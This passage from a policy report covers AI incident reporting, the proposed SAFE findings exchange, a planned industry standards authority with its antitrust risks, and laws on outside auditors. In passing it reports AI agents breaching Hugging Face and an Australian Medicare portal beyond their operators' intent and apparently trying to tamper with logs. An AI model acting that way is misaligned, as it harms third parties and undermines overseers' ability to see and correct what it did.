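The investigators state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. One commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, asked for the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has when it investigates American plane crashes. METR has also called for independent experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root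 cause investigations* reports that METR wants these experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. The embedded evaluators discussed below would at least be on site when something goes wrong.

### Eighty-four days to tell Australia

Another OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it to the public on 23 September, 97 days after the breach, Fladgate reported.

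The 84 days consist of two delays. Between 44 and 74 days passed before OpenAI knew, depending on when in August it found out, and it then took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second delay. The first depends on how closely a company watches its agents and how far back it searches its records.

The Medicare case was slow but not exceptional. Manifold Security, which sells AI security, counted 59 public incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent identified the exact model and version. Manifold benefits if customers worry about agents, and it could count only incidents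 that became public. But its figures suggest that most disclosures do not adequately identify the system, which is the most basic requirement for a complete finding.

### What the reporting laws would have covered

Three sets of rules give developers a deadline for reporting serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are state laws. The third set is the European Union's, where the AI Act requires them to report and the Code of Practice sets the timetable for companies that have signed it.

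| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 to 15 days for other harms |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | New York state | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
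| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Hugging Face | Arguable | No, too early | Probably |
| Medicare portal | Doubtful | No, too early | Doubtful |

The reporting periods run from when the developer learns of the incident or, under the Code, of its model's involvement. If OpenAI learned of its role on 20 July, the Code's five days ended on 25 July and California's 15 days on 4 August. New York's 72 hours, had they applied, would have ended on 23 July. OpenAI published a blog post about the incident on 21 July, so it had enough information to meet all three deadlines. The post does not replace a report to the authorities, and neither the post nor its updates mention one.

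It is less clear whether SB 53 required a report at all, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law reserves that term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An attack by 700 agents on another company's servers would not meet any of these conditions if it hurt nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage.

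The breach might fit one more SB 53 category, which covers a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. There is a reasonable case for reporting it on this basis, because OpenAI designed the July test to measure hacking, not deception, and Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that breaking through a control is not the same as deceiving the person who set it, and that the breach did not increase the risk of a catastrophe.

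The EU Code fits better because it specifically includes cyberattacks among serious breaches. However, the Act regulates models on the European market, and the agents that did most of the damage ran on a research model OpenAI never meant to release. But agents running on GPT‑5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also reproduced an exploit and copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face. If the breach counts as serious, their part in it should be enough for the Code to apply. The Code then requires updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

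Whether the Medicare case would have been reportable depends largely on facts that are not public, such as which model was involved and what it reached. Unauthorised access to a statistics portal may not amount to a serious breach, and nothing suggests that it injured anyone. If the rules had applied, OpenAI would have missed the 72-hour and five-day deadlines by the time it told Australia. It would also have missed California's deadline if it learned of the incident before 26 August.

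Even a report filed on time might not have reached Australia. Under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code's reporting rules, developers report to the authorities that supervise them and don't have to tell the victim. OpenAI could have complied with all three without telling the portal's owner.

No American federal law fills this gap. Bills on incident reporting have stalled in Congress, and the accord leading companies signed at the White House in September neither requires them to notify regulators nor sets a deadline, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. A federal task force is working on ways to report incidents, but it isn't a regulator. In September, OpenAI published its own framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (2026).

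### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

On 4 August the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations convened by the chip maker NVIDIA, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, among the contributors to the draft, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike, NVIDIA and Red Hat.

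Joining SAFE would be voluntary, but members would have to report any case in which an AI system accessed or exploited somebody else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised. They would also have to report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." A company that thought its agent was attacking a simulation would therefore still have to report the event.

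The proposed timetable combines duties that the laws leave out with some they share:

| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | 4 business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

According to Cybersecurity Dive, security, legal and investigative constraints could limit the public report. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have had to send SAFE a confidential report by 24 July, counting from the day it identified its agents. In the Medicare case, the most important rule in this section would have been the duty to notify the victim as soon as possible.

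SAFE would then analyse the reports together to find recurring failures. Its reviews would cover the model and the tools, monitoring, suppliers and human decisions around it. Members would keep prompts, logs, approvals and records of each action so that reviewers could reconstruct what happened. The published guidance could include tests and settings for other companies to reuse. For agents that reach real systems by mistake, the draft suggests blocking outgoing connections by default, listing the permitted targets, and stopping an agent automatically when its permitted scope is uncertain, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). These measures are specific enough for a standards body to adopt, which makes SAFE's planned output more concrete than most of the guidance from the consortia described above.

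Near misses may be the most valuable failures to share. Krell told Infosecurity Magazine that an agent that tests a boundary and fails rarely makes the news, yet other companies running similar systems need to know about it. If OpenAI had promptly shared the late May message board sighting, for example, its competitors could have searched their own logs more than a month before the attack. But there may be far too many such events to share. Fladgate cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents went beyond acceptable bounds, so SAFE would need a strict rule for which ones to send.

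The draft calls for independent governance in which no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could attend as "non-controlling observers". On 2 September the Alliance moved from NVIDIA to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. The move makes the promise of neutrality more credible, but NVIDIA still has an interest in the outcome. Its head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, said the company wanted "to get ahead of the conversation" about new laws on open and closed models.

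SAFE was still a request for comments in September, with no working exchange. The larger problem is the Alliance's membership. Microsoft is a member, but Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not on the list in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Weatherford said the Linux Foundation was vetting hundreds of applicants but did not say whether any of the four had applied. If SAFE had existed in July with the same members, Hugging Face could have reported the attack, but OpenAI would have had no duty to explain it.

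### The comparison with aviation

The Linux Foundation cites the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), an American system dating from the 1970s, as an example of what SAFE could achieve. In December 1974 the crew of a TWA airliner misunderstood an instruction about their approach and hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

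The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976.

| | ASRS | SAFE, as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew | Mainly organisations |
| Who receives reports | NASA, which has no power to punish anyone | A neutral exchange that does not yet exist |
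| What protects the reporter | Removal of names, and limited immunity from FAA penalties | Confidentiality, but no legal immunity |
| Who can turn lessons into rules | The FAA | Nobody within SAFE; regulators or standards bodies would have to adopt them |

The immunity is narrower than people often assume. The FAA may not use a report to NASA as evidence for a penalty, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional, the person reported it to NASA within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the past five years. A pilot who makes an honest mistake therefore has a good reason to report it quickly.

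A company that reports to SAFE gets no such protection. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* points out that regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights under the draft, so a victim's lawyers could demand the records a member had preserved for the industry's benefit. NVIDIA's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from companies, but at that point none had been required to submit a damaging report. The FAA's terms also wouldn't transfer easily, because forgiving a pilot's small error does the public little harm, while a waiver for a developer could deprive a hacked company of compensation. A narrower protection that barred regulators from using the report itself but let victims sue on other evidence would be closer to the aviation model.

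NVIDIA's comparison also merges two separate parts of aviation safety. Justin Boitano, a vice president at the company, told Axios that the software around an agent could serve as its "flight recorder". Flight recorders are used in accident investigations, where the NTSB has legal powers to obtain evidence and publishes its own conclusions. ASRS relies mostly on what people choose to report. SAFE would ask for evidence as detailed as that in an NTSB investigation, but would depend on voluntary cooperation, as ASRS does. It has neither the NTSB's legal powers nor the immunity that encourages pilots to report to NASA.

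In aviation, a mechanic who notices a problem can report it to NASA without asking the airline. Under SAFE, the OpenAI team that saw the message board in late May would probably have had to persuade the company to report it.

NASA can't change aviation rules either. Its analysts remove names from the reports, look for hazards and alert the FAA or whoever else can fix them, such as an airport with confusing runway markings. They also publish a newsletter and a searchable database. The FAA can then change a procedure or regulation, which airlines must follow. The FAA must also respond to the NTSB's recommendations, though it can decline to adopt them. SAFE's guidance would need a similar route into binding rules. Standards organisations could join the exchange and adopt its recommended controls, and a regulator or large customer could then require them.

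## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and the antitrust question

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the alliance behind SAFE in October 2026, but they are planning their own standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set rules for testing models, reporting incidents and accrediting auditors. Because the three companies are competitors, antitrust law limits what they can tell each other and agree to do.

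### How the plan lost its government supervisor

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and then its chief executive, proposed the authority on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

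Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The authority would write the tests with federal agencies and national laboratories and initially update them every quarter, according to The Tribune's *US could set up Standards Body to regulate frontier AI models*. It would eventually keep some tests secret. It could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

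Industry would provide most of the money. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board and hoped to have the body running before the end of the year. Developers had a recent reason to want fixed procedures. After the government restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that summer, the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules.

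Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the government to have more direct control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Amodei's proposal for a federal agency, modelled on the aviation regulator, that could block releases from its first day.

The White House seemed interested in the FINRA model. Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that officials were reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected publicly, according to 李 (*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*).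 The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it went any further.

The companies were probably already talking when Amodei published his 12 September essay calling for slower AI development, since The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports earlier discussions. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

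On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027 and were going ahead without government oversight, although the plan had included a federal supervisor ten weeks earlier.

### What the Authority would do

According to 李, the Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and accredit independent auditors. It would also specify how developers should carry out their existing safety promises.

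The last of these could be quite useful, because voluntary promises are often vague. If a company has promised to test for severe cyber risks before release, the Authority could specify how much elicitation the tests need and how much time outside testers get. But Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would then be helping to interpret their own promises, and they would have an incentive to favor interpretations they already meet.

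The working group has not agreed whether the Authority should run tests itself. CAISI already tests frontier models for the government, but some members doubt that it has the resources to keep up with increasingly complex models, and want to add more tests. The group has not settled how the Authority and CAISI would divide the work.

If the Authority ran its own tests, it would have first-hand evidence for its standards and could check whether a method works before requiring it. But its staff would learn what each company's unreleased models can do and roughly when they will be released, so the Authority would have to keep this information from the other companies. If it only wrote standards, it would need less confidential information but would depend on CAISI, outside testers and the developers for findings.

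It is also unclear which companies the rules would cover. The Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. The first round is not expected to include Meta or many open-model developers, though the Authority could add them if their models became capable enough. Hassabis had wanted the rules to apply to every frontier model, open or closed, from any country. A private body can't impose that on a company that refuses to join, and Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

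Being left out of the Authority's assessments could help or hurt a company. Suppose the Authority assesses only models that score at least 70 on a set of benchmarks, and an open model scores 68. Its developer avoids the cost of an assessment. But if large customers start buying only assessed models, the developer will lose sales because it has no way to get its model assessed. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would carry prestige, which is also why exclusion could hurt a developer.

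Candidates for the senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. The group had not formally approached everyone on its lists. Barnes and Christiano would bring useful experience but also conflicts of interest, because METR might apply for accreditation from the Authority and the Authority would assess OpenAI.

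### Still a plan in December 2026

No established news outlet appears to have reported the Authority's launch by early December 2026. An October claim that it was already operating remains unconfirmed. The companies' target extends into early 2027, so the launch is not yet late.

Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August and is now chair of Google DeepMind. He plans to spend more time on policy and has called for international standards, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The article, published on 4 December, does not mention the Authority.

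The voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September is separate from the Authority and has earlier deadlines. Its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX take part, as do the Authority's three founders.

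If the companies keep to this timetable, they will have chosen auditors before the Authority can accredit any. The Authority would then have to either approve the auditors its founding companies already employ or tell those companies to replace them. Telling them to do so would be difficult for a new organisation that depends on them.

### How it compares with FINRA

According to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026), FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, looks for insider trading and market manipulation, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Most of its power comes from federal law.

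| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Plan reported in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as amended in 1938 | Federal oversight from the start, with compulsory testing later | None reported |
| Supervisor | The SEC | The US government | None |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly every firm that trades securities with the public | Voluntary testing at first, then a condition of selling in the US | Undecided |
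| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | After the voluntary phase, models that fail could not enter the US market | Not set out |
| Board | More public members than industry members | Independent majority | Leadership still under discussion |

FINRA must file rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and must approve most of the important ones. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

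FINRA's threat of expulsion works because a broker it expels can't legally do business with the public. If the Authority expelled OpenAI, the company could keep selling its models. Expulsion would hurt only if governments, insurers or large customers required membership, and none of the reports mentions such a requirement.

SEC supervision also protects the firms that FINRA regulates. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC could review the decision. A developer that thought the Authority had treated it unfairly could sue, but it would have no equivalent agency to appeal to.

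FINRA's position under antitrust law is also stronger. In *United States v. National Association of Securities Dealers* (1975), the Supreme Court found FINRA's predecessor immune from an antitrust claim over restrictions on trading mutual fund shares, because the SEC had extensive power to regulate such restrictions.

A self-regulatory body without that kind of review has less protection. In 1959 the New York Stock Exchange made its members disconnect their private telephone lines to two Dallas securities dealers, without giving the dealers a reason or a hearing. The exchange claimed antitrust immunity because federal law required it to regulate its members. The Supreme Court rejected that claim in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), partly because the SEC had no power to review that kind of decision. The Authority's founders would have an even weaker claim to immunity, since no law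 requires them to regulate anyone.

### What competitors may share and agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn a few types, such as price-fixing, and judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as better products. Private plaintiffs who win can normally collect three times their losses.

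In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department said in a policy statement that companies were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns by sharing information about cyber threats, if they did it properly. The statement covers technical material, such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

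A jailbreak fits this description fairly well. If Anthropic sends Google a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, each can fix its own product and still decide for itself when to release the next one, so customers get two safer products and lose nothing.

An agreement on release dates is different. Suppose both companies plan to launch new models in March but agree to wait until June. Each can delay without losing customers to the other, and the customers wait three months longer. The companies may believe the delay is necessary, but they have still agreed not to compete during those months. According to Mondaq, the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle how the law treats coordination on development pace or release timing.

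Congress made a similar distinction in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act temporarily exempted exchanges of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law, but not exchanges of prices, customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning".

Some safety findings are also competitively sensitive. Competitors who receive a warning about an unreleased model, for example, also learn about a coming product. The developer could send the warning through an intermediary that passes on the test but removes the model's name, score and launch date.

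*The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, calls the legal basis for the laboratories' cooperation untested, so the ratings below are estimates based on general antitrust principles.

| What competitors do | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|
| Send each other a working jailbreak | Low |
| Develop a common test that anyone can use | Low |
| Exchange detailed results for unreleased models | Moderate, because the results can reveal product plans |
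| Agree on a pass mark but make their own release decisions | Depends on the evidence for it and on whom it excludes |
| Agree not to release any model that fails | Higher, since it restricts what they sell |
| Agree that everyone will delay releases or slow development | Highest |

Google both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, so two of the three founders are not fully independent rivals.

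### Legal protection already available

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act lowers the antitrust risk of some joint work. Congress passed the original version in 1984 and extended it to standards organisations in 2004. Courts must weigh the benefits of the covered work against the harms instead of condemning it automatically. If the organisers notify the Justice Department and the FTC in time, normally within 90 days of starting, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses, plus interest and legal costs, instead of three times its losses. For a plaintiff that lost $10 million, this reduces damages from $30 million to $10 million.

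To qualify as a standards organisation, the Authority would need open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, consensus and an appeals process. A body controlled by three companies, with most other developers outside it, might well fail the balance requirement. Even if the Authority qualified, that part of the Act would protect it but not the companies taking part.

The companies could instead register a joint research venture, which would protect them directly. Such a venture can cover experiments, testing and the exchange of research results, but the Act mostly excludes agreements that restrict how members market their own products or what other research they do. A common jailbreak test could therefore qualify, but an agreement to slow AI development almost certainly could not.

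Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe their plan, and the department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. In 2000 it gave a favourable answer to the Electric Power Research Institute, which wanted energy companies to exchange information about cybersecurity. The letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and the department can later change its position. The department reviews only conduct that has not begun, so the Authority's founders would have to ask before they launch.

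Companies lack more general guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines in December 2024. These had described a "safety zone" for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 per cent of the market. The Trump administration asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one when aicentral wrote about it. ICLE, one of the groups that responded, suggested a 25 per cent threshold for research collaborations. Three of the leading AI developers together could easily exceed either figure, so guidance based on market share might not help them much.

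### Hydrolevel: one letter from a committee chairman

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a safety code for boilers, which most states had adopted into law by the time of the dispute. The code requires a device that shuts off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller with a device that included a time delay.

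A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay was acceptable. ASME's staff forwarded the letter to the same chairman, who drafted a reply implying that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then used the reply to discourage customers from buying the device.

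In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that ASME was liable because the men had used its authority, even though it had neither approved the scheme nor benefited from it. The Court reasoned that liability would give standards organisations an incentive to prevent such abuse.

An interpretation of the existing code was enough to harm Hydrolevel, without a change to the code or a vote. A similar abuse could occur at the Authority if a standard required safeguards to "remain effective after release", someone asked whether this excluded models that users can download and modify, and an employee of a company that sells only closed models drafted the answer. Even if the answer were technically right, developers of open models would have good reason to distrust it. The Authority would therefore need conflict-of-interest rules for interpretations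 and accreditation decisions as well as for votes.

### Allied Tube: 230 new members

The National Fire Protection Association publishes an electrical code that many state and local governments adopt. In 1980 its members considered a proposal to allow plastic conduit, the tubing around electrical wires, in more buildings. An expert panel had already approved the change. Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, stood to lose sales to plastic.

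Allied Tube and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting. They included sales agents, employees from unrelated divisions and an executive's wife. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, and group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how to vote. The members rejected the proposal by 394 votes to 390, so it would have passed without the recruits.

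The association's board found that the steel companies had circumvented its rules without breaking them. A maker of plastic conduit sued. Allied Tube relied on a doctrine that protects companies when they lobby the government together, even if they want to harm a competitor. It argued that influencing the code was a form of lobbying because governments routinely adopted the code as law.

The Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988). Companies with a financial interest in the outcome had helped set a private standard, and the standard had harmed the plaintiff in the market independently of any law. The Court left companies free to argue for their products with accurate scientific evidence before a non-partisan body.

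The Authority's founders may hope that governments will eventually adopt its standards. Under the ruling, that hope would not protect them from antitrust liability if they wrote a standard to exclude a competitor and customers stopped buying from that company. They also would not need to recruit 230 people, because a body with three founding companies could start with its votes concentrated among them. Abuse would be harder if outside members had real voting power and the Authority published its reasons and allowed appeals to people who don't work for a competitor.

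### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei wants developers to slow down together. He warned that AI agents might be able to shut down the internet in as little as six months. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to competitors, so every company may keep racing even if all of them would prefer to slow down. An agreement could solve this, but it could violate antitrust law. Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

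An older ruling supports his concern about the law. A society of engineers had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to accept the dangers of competition as a defence. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument.

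The companies disagree about what antitrust relief they need. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said he saw no need for the three companies to get a waiver to discuss safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which seems to go far beyond Amodei's narrow waiver for conversations.

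FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson objected to companies asking for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thinks the regulations would protect established companies from newcomers. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington, according to Mondaq. At Georgetown University on 15 September, he had said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the combination, though he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

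Smaller competitors share the suspicion. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

The Justice Department has taken a milder position. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who heads its Antitrust Division, suggested that existing law can allow coordination on safety. He alluded to the 2014 statement and promised a meeting to any frontier lab with a concern. The department was reportedly considering updated guidance.

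Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, also thinks an exemption is unnecessary. He argued that companies can make safe products without coordinating, and that antitrust law does not prohibit genuine collaboration on safety and security. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that several existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

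Kanter and Miller are persuasive about most of the Authority's planned work. Common test methods, incident reports and accredited auditors are ordinary work for a standards organisation, and the law already gives it some protection. An agreement to slow the release of new capabilities is much harder to fit into existing law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether antitrust law should treat such an agreement as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. The engineers' case suggests that it would need special protection.

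The FTC and the Justice Department can promise not to sue, but customers, competitors and state governments could still bring cases, and foreign authorities could apply their own laws. Only Congress could give the companies broad immunity under American antitrust law. It would have to draft the exemption carefully, because Hydrolevel and the maker of plastic conduit both won private lawsuits. If an exemption covered everything the Authority did, a company in the same position might have no remedy.

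A regulator with legal powers could slow releases without any agreement between competitors. Under Amodei's aviation-style system, a federal agency would decide whether each AI model could go on sale. The body Hassabis originally proposed would have had a government supervisor to check any coordinated slowdown. The three companies now plan to go without that supervisor, which makes the slowdown the hardest part of the proposal to defend in court.

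They could still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter that covers testing, incident reports and accreditation but not the pace of development. The request would need to explain who can join the Authority, what information its members will exchange and how outsiders can challenge its decisions.

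## Outside verifiers and the laws that rely on them

A government can have private verifiers check AI developers instead of running the tests itself. It sets rules for the verifiers and leaves each developer to hire one, much as companies hire accountants to audit their books. Illinois and California passed laws of this kind in 2026, and a bill in Congress would go further than either.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), enacted in early July, requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Illinois was the first state to require this, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

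Two California bills became law on 9 September. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, and SB 813 lets the state designate some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and *SB 813* (2026) contain the enacted texts.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a federal licence for IVOs. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, took it from a broader draft of their own, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September.

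| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act (bill), IVO provisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hire a verifier | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Nobody | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who approves the verifier | Nobody; the developer chooses | The state registers it | The state designates it | The Commerce Department licenses it |
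| What it checks against | The Act and the developer's own framework | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | Methods the verifier proposes | Whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |
| What the developer must hand over | All materials reasonably necessary | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Records, and access to staff and systems |
| Who gets the report | The developer, then the public with redactions | The developer | Not specified | The government and the developer |
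| Penalty | Fines for the developer | Removal of the auditor from the register | Loss of designation | Loss of licence |

### Illinois: an audit against the company's own plan

Under the Illinois law, each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but the company chooses those thresholds. From 2028, the auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the Act, explains any material deviation and assesses the company's internal controls.

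When auditors check companies against their own promises, the more careful company can get the worse report. If a company promises outside testers three weeks with every new model and once gives them only two, its auditor may have to report a deviation. Another company that promises only "appropriate" outside testing can allow three days without its auditor finding anything wrong. The first company's lawyers will probably suggest a vaguer promise the next year.

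An audit like this can still find serious faults. Even without an agreed test score, for example, an auditor can check how warnings pass between teams, which was OpenAI's problem before the Hugging Face attack. But a yearly audit might find such a fault too late.

The developer must show the auditor unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, but it may make the auditor read them on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. Because the Illinois legislation refers to access to "materials", a developer could argue that the auditor may read its test results but not rerun the tests.

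Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also get the redacted copy. If a company can justify removing a finding as a trade secret or a security risk, the officials who enforce the law may not see it either.

Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Violations include skipping the audit and breaking one's own framework, according to a May version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026). A $1 million fine would be about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and negligible for the leading developers.

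### California: verification without a duty to use it

From January 2029, anyone must register under AB 1405 before selling or conducting an audit of the AI controls that state law requires. To register, an auditor pays a fee, lists the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. Registration does not test the auditor's competence. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem.

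The auditor's report must list any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. This list would help a reader judge the result, but AB 1405 only requires the auditor to give the report to the company it audited.

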